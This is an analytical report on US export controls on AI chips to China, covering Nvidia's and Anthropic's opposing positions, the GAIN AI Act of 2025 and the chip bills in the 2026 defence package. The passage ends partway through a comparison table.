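### What the controls cost Nvidia and AMD

When the H20 licence requirement took effect in April 2025, Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion and AMD expected up to about $800 million. These charges covered stock the companies could no longer sell and supplies they had promised to buy, but not lost future sales. Nvidia's actual charge was $4.5 billion, in a year when its net profit was $120 billion.

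The effect on sales was larger. Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China fell from $9.7 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $4.0 billion in the next quarter. The annual figures below come from *Segment Information* (2026), a note in Nvidia's accounts, and the half-year figures come from a quarterly filing by Nvidia (2026).

| Period | Revenue from Chinese customers | Total revenue | Chinese share |
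|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |
| Half-year to July 2026 | $12.4 billion | $177.8 billion | 7% |

Nvidia's revenue in China doubled in the year after the October 2023 controls, so they slowed its business there less than the complaints about them suggest. The halt in sales of its H20 chip to China hurt that business more.

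The table groups customers by the location of their headquarters, but their chips may go elsewhere. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers were $7.9 billion, but H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of its $89 billion data-centre revenue. So at least $7 billion must have come from other products or from machines that Chinese companies bought for use or resale abroad.

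Huang valued the Chinese market much more highly. In August 2025 he suggested that it could bring Nvidia $50 billion that year "if we were able to address it with competitive products" (Fortune, 2025). That is about $30 billion more than Nvidia received from all its Chinese customers in the year to January 2026, a difference equal to 14% of its total revenue. The true loss was probably smaller, because Nvidia could sell much of the same factory output to other customers, and its revenue still grew by 65% that year. In the autumn of 2026, Nvidia gave up licensed sales worth only about 2% of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue.

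A seller with so much demand elsewhere can live without China for now. Nvidia's public case is mostly about what happens later.

### The protected market for Huawei

In remarks prepared for two House committees on December 1, 2026, Huang argued that restrictions on American suppliers could give Huawei a protected Chinese market in which to expand its scale, technology and standards. He warned against repeating "the same mistake we made with 5G", according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). He had made the argument for years, telling investors in 2025 that shielding Chinese chipmakers from competition "only strengthens them abroad", quoted in ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

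This could happen in two ways. Huawei could use its Chinese revenue to pay for research and to lower the cost of each chip. Developers could get used to writing software for Huawei's chips, which would make their models run better on Huawei's hardware than on Nvidia's. Nvidia warned its investors that open models could reduce demand for its products if people ran them on competitors' systems. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so the effect could reach well beyond China.

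The history of the H20 gives this argument some support. Chinese companies bought large quantities of Nvidia's chips until the US government halted sales in April 2025. When it allowed sales again three months later, hardly anyone bought the H20, and a year after that James reported that domestic chips had taken over the Chinese market. A company planning a data centre has good reason to avoid a supplier whose government may halt sales at any time. The reversals may therefore have helped Huawei more than a consistently strict or consistently loose policy would have.

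But Beijing was also protecting its chip market. In 2026 Chinese restrictions stopped Nvidia from selling H200s for which it had American licences, and it took a $0.4 billion charge as a result. When Huang returned in November, the state-backed newspaper Global Times responded with an editorial stressing the need for self-reliance in chips. If Beijing is going to reserve the market for domestic companies anyway, looser American rules will not open it. The American controls probably strengthened this policy, but the Chinese government had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, seven years before the first of these controls.

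The best evidence against Nvidia's argument is the order for 2 million H200s. Chinese companies would hardly have offered $54 billion for an older American chip if Huawei could have supplied what they needed. A protected market most helps a manufacturer that lacks customers, but Huawei's main problem was making enough working chips. Its large share of Chinese sales is consistent with this, since a company can dominate a market without meeting demand. Large sales outside China would be better evidence that Huawei had become the global competitor Huang fears.

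Huang told the committees that national security required some boundaries and that American companies should be free to compete within them. In January 2026 Nvidia supported the H200 rule, a restriction that let it sell more than the previous one had. It called the rule "a thoughtful balance" and accused its critics of "unintentionally promoting the interests of foreign competitors".

### Amodei's case for strict controls

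Dario Amodei set out the opposite view in January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. DeepSeek had reported training V3, the model R1 was built on, for only about $6 million, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. Some commentators concluded that the export controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might even be speeding up Chinese progress, because engineers short of chips had learned to use them more efficiently.

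Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's costs were roughly what anyone should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier for "a few $10M's", so a comparable model should by then have cost three or four times less. He also judged V3 to be about a factor of two behind the American models, so a cost about eight times lower than Sonnet's would be normal. Eight times V3's $6 million is $48 million, which fits his description of Sonnet's cost.

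The calculation is plausible, but it depends on two estimates by the head of a competing company. Amodei's other point, that DeepSeek was not especially short of chips, is easier to accept. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion, and he thought the major American companies had only two or three times as many. If so, its success is weak evidence of how a company would fare if the controls did deprive it of chips.

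He also expected chips to remain as important when training became cheaper, because companies would spend the savings on larger models, since a more capable model is worth so much to them. He thought that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027.

American companies would have those chips, and Amodei's concern was whether China would too. He feared that with them, China could put more of its talent and money into military uses and take "a commanding lead on the global stage". Otherwise, he expected the United States and its allies to be ahead, perhaps for a long time, since AI can help build better AI. He thought only well-enforced export controls could keep millions of chips out of China. He wanted the government to ban the H20 as well, and denied that controls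 were "a way to duck the competition".

Amodei was probably too confident about smuggling. He wrote that a buyer could hide $1 billion of purchases but would struggle to hide even $10 billion. At $30,000 each, the chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in 2024 and 2025 would cost between $9 billion and $48 billion. But the compute gap he predicted did appear. Even with the highest smuggling estimate added, Chinese companies owned little more than half as much compute as Google alone at the end of 2025.

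Anthropic kept this position after the H200 decision. "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China," Amodei said in a policy statement on July 27, 2026, quoted by EconoTimes. The company also asked for stronger action against smuggling. A ban on equipment sales matters for the argument over Huawei because a protected market is of limited use to a manufacturer that cannot buy the machines to expand production.

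### What Anthropic gains and gives up

Strict controls would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. Alibaba, one of the approved H200 buyers, develops the Qwen models, and ByteDance and Tencent also develop their own models. Two million H200s would have given Chinese companies as a group more new computing power than either OpenAI or Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

Chip prices give Anthropic another reason to oppose the sales. In January 2026 Huang said that Nvidia was increasing production to meet strong demand, including from China, and that this demand was raising the price of renting chips in the cloud, according to Fox Business. Anthropic rented nearly all of its chips. Nvidia had to certify that American supply was sufficient, which gave buyers like Anthropic some protection, but less than they would have had under the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill that would have put American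 customers first.

Anthropic's position on chip sales to China does not reduce its own sales, because it had already made a separate decision to stop serving Chinese-controlled companies.

Anthropic took some risk by publicly opposing the interests of Nvidia, which had agreed to invest in it and whose chips it uses. In his July statement, Amodei asked the government to close a market that Nvidia was trying to open. But closing that market would serve Anthropic's commercial interests as well as its stated concern for security.

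### The other firms

The clearest dated statements from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta come from the debate over the Diffusion Rule, before the H200 decision. None of the four firms said in those statements whether Nvidia should sell H20s or H200s to China. A firm can want to keep Chinese customers off its own cloud and still have no objection to Nvidia's sales, or the reverse. The table therefore lists the statements but records these firms' positions on the H200 as not established, rather than recording the firms as silent.

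| Firm | Chips owned, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Related statement | Position on H200 sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | Supported the Diffusion Rule's security aims, March 2025 | Not established |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | Keep adversaries off advanced AI services, February 2025 | Not established |
| Meta | 2.3 million | Worried about controls on open-weight models, March 2025 | Not established |
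| Oracle | just over 1 million | Accepted controls on the most advanced training, January 2025 | Not established |
| OpenAI | almost none | Some export limits still necessary, May 2025 | Not established |
| Anthropic | almost none | No powerful chips for China, July 2026 | Against |
| Nvidia | no large fleet known | Compete within security limits, December 2026 | For |

Neither Nvidia nor Anthropic was a large owner of AI chips in 2025, yet they took opposite sides on chip sales to China. They differed in their exposure to Chinese customers, who provided 19% of Nvidia's revenue in the year before the H20 halt and whom Anthropic later turned away. AMD, which also sells chips to China, sought licences and accepted the 15% deal, as Nvidia did.

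However, companies with Chinese customers can have different interests. If ByteDance cannot import H200s, it has more reason to rent chips abroad from Oracle, so a ban on sales could help Oracle while it hurts Nvidia. Oracle would lose that advantage if the government also restricted rentals, as it began to do in November 2026. CoreWeave owned nearly as many chips as Oracle, but it would benefit from a sales ban in the same way only if it had Chinese customers.

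## The GAIN AI Act of 2025

In the autumn of 2025, while the Trump administration was reopening chip sales to China, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, tried to give American customers priority over Chinese ones. They proposed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Nvidia fought it, while Microsoft and Amazon, two of the three largest owners of AI chips, backed it. Large owners had not sided so clearly with a restriction in any earlier dispute, so this is the best evidence for the claim that compute-rich firms favour restrictions.

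### What a seller would have had to certify

Under the act, a company that wanted to sell advanced chips to China or another "country of concern" could get a licence only by certifying that American buyers came first. Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced the most detailed version in November, as the U.S. Congress' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). The seller had to do four things:

1. Publish a notice offering the chips to American buyers and wait at least 15 business days for requests.
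2. Give preference to any American who asked for some or all of the chips and took real steps to buy them within another 15 business days.
3. Certify that it had no backlog of American orders for the same chip, or for a similar one from the same production lines, and could not reasonably foresee the export causing one within 12 months.
4. Certify that foreign buyers were not getting better prices or terms.

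The Commerce Department had to refuse any licence application that lacked the certificate. A backlog meant documented orders the seller could not fill within normal delivery times. If several American buyers wanted the same chips, officials could not choose between them, so the seller decided.

The bill covered data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, about 30% of an H100's. It also covered slower chips if they had high enough performance per unit of area, or fast enough memory or connections. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, objected that the act would cover even chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. One of these was the H20, which had a TPP of only about 2,300 but very fast memory.

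The September amendment, printed in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), was harsher in tone. It included a non-binding "sense of Congress" that the government should refuse all licences for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and should restrict slower chips for as long as Americans were waiting for them.

### The exemption for trusted companies

Unlike the September amendment, the November bill also included an exemption that let a "trusted United States person", in practice an approved American company, ship chips without a licence to its own data centres outside countries of concern. The company had to keep ownership and control of the chips, meet security standards and submit to yearly audits or attestations. It could not put most of its computing power abroad, and investors from countries of concern could hold no more than 10% of the company.

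Cloud companies had good reason to want the exemption. After the Diffusion Rule ended, older rules still required licences to export advanced chips to some friendly countries, including the United Arab Emirates, where Microsoft was expanding. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had described something close to the exemption in July 2025. He called for "a trusted cloud, a trusted data center" abroad and warned against burdensome export controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Microsoft President Hopes US Builds on AI Chip Deal With UAE* (2025).

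The exemption was also much looser than the Diffusion Rule's 7% limit for any one middle-group country. Based on Microsoft's fleet at the end of 2025, that limit would have been about 240,000 H100-equivalents, while the exemption would have allowed around 1.7 million.

The bill's list of conditions also did not forbid trusted companies from renting these chips to Chinese customers. A Chinese company that lost its place in the queue for chips might therefore have rented them in an American-owned data centre in another country, unless the Commerce Department's regulations prohibited it.

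### Who took sides

Most of what is known about the companies' positions comes from a Wall Street Journal report of November 13, which Reuters summarised but could not verify. Microsoft had publicly supported the act, and officials at Amazon's cloud unit had privately told Senate staff that they also supported it, according to Ammon News' *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China*. Amazon declined to comment. The same report listed Anthropic as a supporter and Meta and Google as having taken no position.

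The table also shows Epoch AI's estimate of each firm's share of Nvidia's chip sales in 2025 and whether the firm rents computing to customers abroad, because both bear on the firm's interest.

| Firm | Position | Evidence | Share of Nvidia's sales | Foreign cloud customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | None | Press report | about 9% | Yes |
| Microsoft | For | Public support, as reported | 21% | Yes |
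| Amazon | For | Private lobbying, as reported | about 9% | Yes |
| Meta | None | Press report | 13% | No |
| Anthropic | For | Press report, plus a filing that lists the act | Rents its chips | No |
| Nvidia | Against | Its own statements | Seller | No |

Anthropic's filing is limited evidence of its position, because American lobbying disclosures list the bills a company discussed but not which side it took. They do show how much companies spent. Nvidia's lobbying spending rose from $620,000 in the second quarter of 2025 to $1.9 million in the third, while Anthropic's reached $1 million for the first time, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

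*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Nvidia spent $4.9 million on lobbying in 2025, up from $640,000 in 2024. It puts Microsoft's 2025 spending at $9.36 million, Amazon's at $17.89 million, Meta's at $26.29 million and that of Alphabet, Google's parent, at $13.10 million. These totals include lobbying on issues other than the act. Nvidia also lobbied on energy and quantum computing, for example, and the larger companies on everything from taxes to online safety. Nvidia, which opposed the act, still spent less on lobbying overall than either Microsoft or Amazon, which supported it.

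The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip makers' trade group, also opposed the act, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025).

### Whether American buyers were short of chips

The act's supporters argued that Americans were waiting for chips while Nvidia sold to China. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, made this argument in a September letter to Senate leaders that the conservative think tank American Compass also signed. In late 2024, customers had booked Nvidia's new Blackwell chips about 12 months ahead, and smaller American buyers had to wait longest. Chips for China used the same scarce memory and packaging lines, so selling more of them would leave fewer for other buyers.

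The letter also quoted Jensen Huang, who had told investors in August, "Everything's sold out. H100s sold out. H200s are sold out." The quote is less of an admission in the fuller version given in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, where Huang began with "The buzz is" and went on to describe startups scrambling for capacity. Nvidia later said that a shortage of chips to rent was different from a shortage of chips to buy, though this distinction does little to help startups that rent.

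Nvidia said, "We never deprive American customers in order to serve the rest of the world." CSIS quoted this statement and also quoted Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who had seen no chip shortage in July and expected none for a couple of years.

Better evidence against a chip shortage came from the act's own supporters. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) quotes remarks that executives made to investors at the end of October. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that "maybe the bottleneck is power" and that it might move to chips at some point. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said of the past few years, "We were short the space or the power." Two weeks later, the Journal reported that both companies wanted a law giving them priority over China in buying chips.

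Americans for Responsible Innovation responded that if chips were plentiful, Nvidia could easily certify that no American was waiting, so the act would not burden it. This is nearly right, but even with ample stock, Nvidia would have had to wait at least three weeks before applying for a licence, and a Chinese customer could not have been sure of a deal until the notice period ended.

Sales to China can hardly have caused much of a shortage in late 2025, since Nvidia had sold only about $60 million of H20s under its new licences. The risk was that the government might approve larger sales later. The later Chinese order for 2 million H200s was large enough to compete with American demand.

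### What the supporters stood to gain

Some outlets interpreted the Journal's report much as critics of the big AI companies would. The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* described the act as giving Amazon and Microsoft priority access to chips, and Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill* described each company as seeking an edge over its rivals.

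The rivals of Microsoft and Amazon that the act would have disadvantaged were mostly Chinese. Every American buyer would have had the right of first refusal, so a university or a ten-person startup would have had the same legal priority over Alibaba as Microsoft. Warren defended the amendment on this ground in the Senate Banking Committee's *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage*, naming small businesses and startups as the customers it would protect. Nvidia would also have lost out, but it supplied Microsoft and Amazon and did not compete with either for cloud customers on any large scale.

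Small American buyers would probably still have gained less than large ones. The act put American buyers ahead of foreign ones but didn't rank Americans against each other, so Nvidia could have kept serving its biggest customers first. The September version would have created an online portal and let small buyers combine their requests to match a large Chinese order, but the November bill dropped both provisions. The exemption would have helped only companies with data centres abroad. Still, the act would not have moved startups further back in the queue, which suggests it was not meant to suppress them.

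The act's likely effect on prices also weakens the claim. Like other export limits, the act would probably have made chips cheaper in the United States, so a firm that wanted to profit from scarcity would have opposed it. Microsoft and Amazon, like Anthropic, stood to gain as buyers.

The licence exemption may well have mattered more to the cloud companies than priority over Chinese buyers. There were few Chinese orders in November 2025, and Microsoft had struggled to find space and power for its chips. Permission to build in the Gulf without a licence would have helped immediately. This is an inference from what the companies told investors and what the bill offered, and Microsoft may also have supported the earlier version of the bill. If the inference is correct, Microsoft wanted much the same thing as it did in the dispute over the Diffusion Rule.

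### Google and Meta

Google may have stayed silent on the act because it needed Nvidia less than the other large owners did, since nearly four-fifths of its computing power came from its own TPUs. But Amazon, which also designs chips and bought about the same share of Nvidia's output as Google, supported the act. Google also had a foreign cloud business and had objected to the Diffusion Rule, so the exemption should have appealed to it.

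The November bill excluded chips "designed and manufactured exclusively for internal use" from the certification. This exclusion gave Google no reason to support the act and little reason to oppose it over its TPUs, though any TPUs it sold to other companies would not have qualified.

The explanation is stronger for Meta, which had no cloud customers abroad and so had less to gain from the exemption than Microsoft or Amazon. But Meta bought more from Nvidia than Amazon did and would have gained at least as much from priority for chips. If priority had been the main attraction, Meta should have supported the bill too. Both companies may also have preferred not to antagonize the White House or their chip supplier, and neither has given a reason.

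### The critics and the sponsors

CSIS's main objection was that the act had drifted from national security into protectionism. On this view, the government has no security reason to ration chips too weak to threaten the United States, and China should not get dangerous chips merely because no American wants them. The sponsors did not really dispute the first point, and thought serving American customers first was a good enough reason by itself. On a podcast, Banks called the measure "simply an American first amendment to the NDAA defense bill", according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025).

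CSIS also accused Congress of reviving the Diffusion Rule. The comparison has some basis in the September text, which required a licence for exports to every country not on one of three lists of friendly countries. The certification, however, applied only to embargoed countries and countries with close military ties to them. The November bill limited both requirements to buyers located in countries of concern or controlled from them, so it added no new obstacle to sales to a Polish or Indian company.

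Brookings focused on how the certification would work in the market, arguing that a buyer who knows someone else can take the chips at the last minute will offer less or go elsewhere. Public notices of coming sales would push down the price of American chips, and foreign chip makers could use the information in their own negotiations. Sellers would also have to predict backlogs a year ahead, and a problem at a factory they did not own could make those predictions wrong.

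The sponsors had already dealt with part of this. The September amendment would have made sellers announce the price and quantity of each deal, but the November bill protected prices, contract terms and customers' names from disclosure. It also required a seller's forecast to be judged by what the seller knew at the time. Brookings was right that "commercially standard" delivery times are hard to define, and the bill's effect depended heavily on them. If a year's wait was standard for a new chip, a customer who had waited eleven months would not have counted as part of a backlog. If regulators thought three months was standard, one large unfilled order from Microsoft could have blocked every sale of that chip to China.

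Brookings disclosed at the end of the article that Amazon and Microsoft are both donors. Both companies supported the act that the article attacked, so the donations are no reason to discount its argument.

### Removal from the defence bill

The Senate passed its version of the defence bill by 77 votes to 20 on October 9. The GAIN AI Act was in a package of amendments that leaders considered uncontroversial, so the vote is weak evidence of how many senators would have backed it on its own. The House had passed a defence bill without the act in September, and negotiators had to settle the difference.

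The White House was already working against the act. David Sacks had been urging Republican senators to drop it since September, according to the law firm Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). Another law firm, Mintz (2025), explained that the administration feared the requirement would drive foreign customers to Chinese suppliers. The administration had just agreed to let Nvidia sell to China in return for a share of the revenue. By November officials were also telling Banks that the act would have little effect because the Commerce Department already controlled chip exports, though in that case Nvidia would have had little reason to oppose it so strongly.

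In the third week of November, the White House's legislative office joined Sacks in calling lawmakers, including the House majority leader, Steve Scalise. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) put the act's chances at "slim to none" after that. On December 3, Huang met Trump and members of Congress in Washington. The same day, Bloomberg reported that negotiators had left the act out. The story, reprinted by Transport Topics as *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, called the result a loss for Microsoft and Amazon and credited Nvidia's lobbying. But Sacks had long favoured selling more chips to China, and nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much Huang's visits added.

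The Senate approved the final defence bill on December 17, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). By then Trump had announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Two months later, Warren described a new bill with Banks as a "re-work" of the GAIN AI Act, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026).

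## The chip bills in the 2026 defence package

Senator Banks tried again in 2026, with more support. By July, Senate leaders had agreed to add three measures to their version of the annual defence bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act limits chip sales to China, the Chip Security Act requires exporters to track their chips, and the MATCH Act limits sales of the machines that make chips. In September, a trade association representing much of the AI industry asked Congress to remove all three. By December 3, the three measures were close to passing. Nvidia, which had fought hardest against the GAIN AI Act, was by then saying that Congress and the administration should decide how many chips China could buy.

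### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the first version in December 2025, soon after President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. Mast wanted Congress to oversee chip exports as it oversees arms sales. The draft applied to any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). Lawfare noted that the White House AI czar criticised the bill. Mast's committee still approved it in January by 42 votes to 2, according to the think tank American Compass.

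The version in the Senate's defence bill has a separate rule for the best chips, barring sales of those as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwells to China and other countries of concern for 18 months. An earlier draft had set the ban at two years, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The Trump administration was already refusing these sales, so the bill mainly stops it from reversing that policy.

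Less advanced chips such as the H200 would still need licences, and the Commerce Department could not give blanket approvals. Before granting a licence, it would have to certify to Congress that the export would not undermine American supply, divert factory capacity, break existing rules on who may use the chips, or help unauthorised users reach them remotely. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents this as building on the GAIN AI Act, but GAIN would have required the seller, not the Commerce Department, to certify that Americans were not waiting for chips.

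Congress would also get 30 days to review each proposed licence and could block it by enacting a joint resolution of disapproval, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill. This power is limited because a joint resolution needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto, and the president's Commerce Department would have proposed the licence.

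The certificate might matter more. While chip factories are full, officials could refuse almost any sale by reading the clause on factory capacity strictly, or approve hundreds of thousands of H200s by reading it loosely.

### The Chip Security and MATCH Acts

Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act targets smuggling by directing the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported advanced AI chips. Exporters would have to notify the government if a chip was diverted or tampered with, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar version 42-0 in March.

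The main industry argument against the act came from the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association. ITI official Mike Flynn argued in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that compulsory tracking would make foreign customers suspect that Washington controlled their computers, and that Chinese companies would advertise their own chips as "tracking-free". He also objected that the latest draft raised the possibility of "workload verification", which could mean telling the US government what customers were doing with their chips.

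The second objection is more persuasive than the first. A hospital or a foreign ministry may not mind if Nvidia knows which building its chips are in, but it has good reason to keep its computing tasks private. Flynn accepted that companies have valid commercial reasons to verify locations, so the dispute was about a legal requirement and its scope. Buyers who preferred untracked Chinese chips might also have had trouble finding them, because Chinese factories could not meet demand at home.

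The MATCH Act restricts the equipment that factories need to make chips, an earlier stage than sale, rental or training. The Commerce and State departments would ask allied governments to adopt American controls on sales to chipmakers in adversary countries. The allies would have 150 days to do so, after which the United States would apply its own controls to their companies (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The firms with the most to lose are ASML, a Dutch maker of the machines that print circuits on silicon, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Negotiators softened one clause so that ASML could service restricted machines in China with American permission, instead of having to stop.

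The AI firms have little direct stake in this bill, and Nvidia might even gain from it, since Huawei would find it harder to expand.

### Renting chips abroad

In November 2026 the Commerce Department began to restrict rentals of advanced chips, which a ban on sales does not cover. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Al-Eqtisadiah's *Congress moves to tighten curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026, in Arabic) describes the rule as a first step towards keeping Chinese companies away from clusters that could train advanced models.

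Chinese AI companies had expected a rule like this and were trying to rent more Nvidia-based computing outside China in the days before it, according to *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times. Lawmakers were also promoting a fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department clear powers over such rentals. By December, negotiators had a version of the AI OVERWATCH Act with its own provisions on remote access, which Senator Dave McCormick supported.

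Restrictions on rental reduce the income of companies that own chips abroad, so in this case owning a large fleet gives a company a reason to oppose them. Rental restrictions could also cost Nvidia more than the bar on Blackwell sales, which covers only sales the government had already forbidden. If Chinese companies could no longer use Nvidia's machines abroad, Nvidia would have to find other buyers for them, though in 2026 that was not hard.

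### How close the bills were to becoming law

Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose agreement the negotiators needed. He first backed the bills on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quoted Politico. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to put all three in the final defence bill, and Faisal, citing Bloomberg, wrote that the text could appear that week. Both chambers still had to vote on it and the president had to sign it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

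The White House had stopped the GAIN AI Act at the same stage a year earlier. It also opposed the new bills, according to *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026), an August report on three conservative groups that supported them. But officials had given senators technical help with the text, and Trump had said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwell chips. If he vetoed the defence bill over AI OVERWATCH, he would be rejecting a ban on chip sales even though he opposed those sales himself.

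### The trade letter

On September 3, ITI and other industry groups asked the leaders of the two armed services committees to remove the three bills. They argued that the bills would weaken American companies in world markets and called the 18 months in the AI OVERWATCH Act "an eternity". ITI's members include Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and AMD.

Anthropic, also a member of ITI, supported all three bills and left the group over the letter, according to *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026). An ITI spokesperson confirmed that this was why Anthropic left and described the letter as the "broad consensus position" of the members, adding, "Our membership is aligned".

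At least one member was clearly not aligned when the letter went out. ITI had been more careful a year earlier, when it wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the GAIN AI Act, the Chip Security Act and some of the proposed limits on remote access. ITI (2025) said in a footnote that the earlier letter reflected the collective opinions of its 80 members "and not the position of any one company". Microsoft and Amazon, both long-standing members, were supporting the GAIN AI Act within weeks.

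Members can also accept the same letter for different reasons. A chip seller may care about AI OVERWATCH, a cloud company about remote access and an equipment maker about MATCH, and each may tolerate the others' complaints in return for support on its own. The lobbying appeared to differ by bill, according to the July report on Banks's website. So the letter shows that ITI's other members accepted its position, or at least that none of them is known to have quit over it, but not that Google or OpenAI wanted Congress to drop any particular bill.

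OpenAI published a long policy statement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), the day after Anthropic's departure became public. The statement called for mandatory federal safety rules for the leading laboratories, endorsed four Californian bills and defended open-weight models, but did not mention any of the three chip bills. OpenAI had told senators in 2025 that some export limits were still necessary, so it may not have agreed with all of ITI's letter. Google, Microsoft and Meta are not known to have made their own statements on the bills either.

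The table lists each firm's own position. It leaves out the ITI letter, which is too weak to count as one.

| Firm | Chips owned, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Own statement on the three bills | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | None known | Not established |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | None known | Not established |
| Meta | 2.3 million | None known | Not established |
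| OpenAI | almost none | Did not mention them in its September statement | Not established |
| Anthropic | almost none | Supported all three and left ITI | For |
| Nvidia | no large fleet known | Wanted Congress and the administration to set limits, from November 30 | Opposed limits, then accepted them |

Anthropic's departure from the trade association is better evidence of its views than another letter would have been, because a company that leaves loses some influence on every other issue the association handles. It is weaker evidence of Anthropic's motive, since the bills would hold back its Chinese competitors, as the earlier controls did. The departure is also relevant to whether chip holdings predict a company's position. Anthropic rented nearly all its chips when it asked for strict export controls in January 2025. By September 2026 it was due to receive large numbers of its own TPUs,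 and it still wanted strict controls.

### Nvidia's campaign

Nvidia had spent more than a year opposing such measures. Its lobbyists' disclosures listed the Chip Security Act and the previous year's defence bill, according to the lobbying tracker Legis1. Nvidia and other companies had also argued through an industry group that chip tracking was untested and perhaps not technically feasible. In August 2026 Nvidia formed a political action committee, a fund for donations to candidates (Lee, 2026, *Nvidia forms PAC to expand Washington lobbying*).

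Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, led the effort to sell more chips to China and spoke to officials several times a day, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. CBS put the budget at $10.5 million, but Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, found that this figure only partly matched Nvidia's own disclosures. The total may include spending by a trade association such as the Semiconductor Industry Association, so it does not reliably measure what Nvidia itself spent.

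In September Nvidia was still playing down the issue. It had told reporters that the Chinese military did not buy its chips and that the H200 licences had attracted little interest.

### November 2026

Huang resigned on November 12 over a scandal involving a businesswoman who had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that the US government suspected of helping China obtain restricted chips. The same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress was developing a consensus on limiting chip exports to China. Two senior Democrats opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*.

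Nvidia announced its new approach on November 30, a week after Huang returned and one day before his scheduled appearance in Congress (ABC News, *Nvidia announces new measures on national security, export control compliance*, 2026). The company would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for proving where chips are. It created the post of chief compliance officer and two other senior security roles. It said that it was applying the new remote-access rule worldwide and that it supported efforts to make the rule law. Nvidia also wanted Congress and the administration to decide which chips countries of concern could buy, and how many, and expressed "confidence in Congress" to set the limits (Stanciuc, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, 2026).

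Huang went further when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, acknowledging that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He added in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), that no company could stop this alone. Eighteen months earlier, an Nvidia spokesperson had dismissed Anthropic's examples of smuggling as "tall tales". Huang's denial about Megaspeed was narrower. He said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them, which leaves open where the chips went.

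| Issue | Nvidia's earlier position | Position from November 30 to December 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
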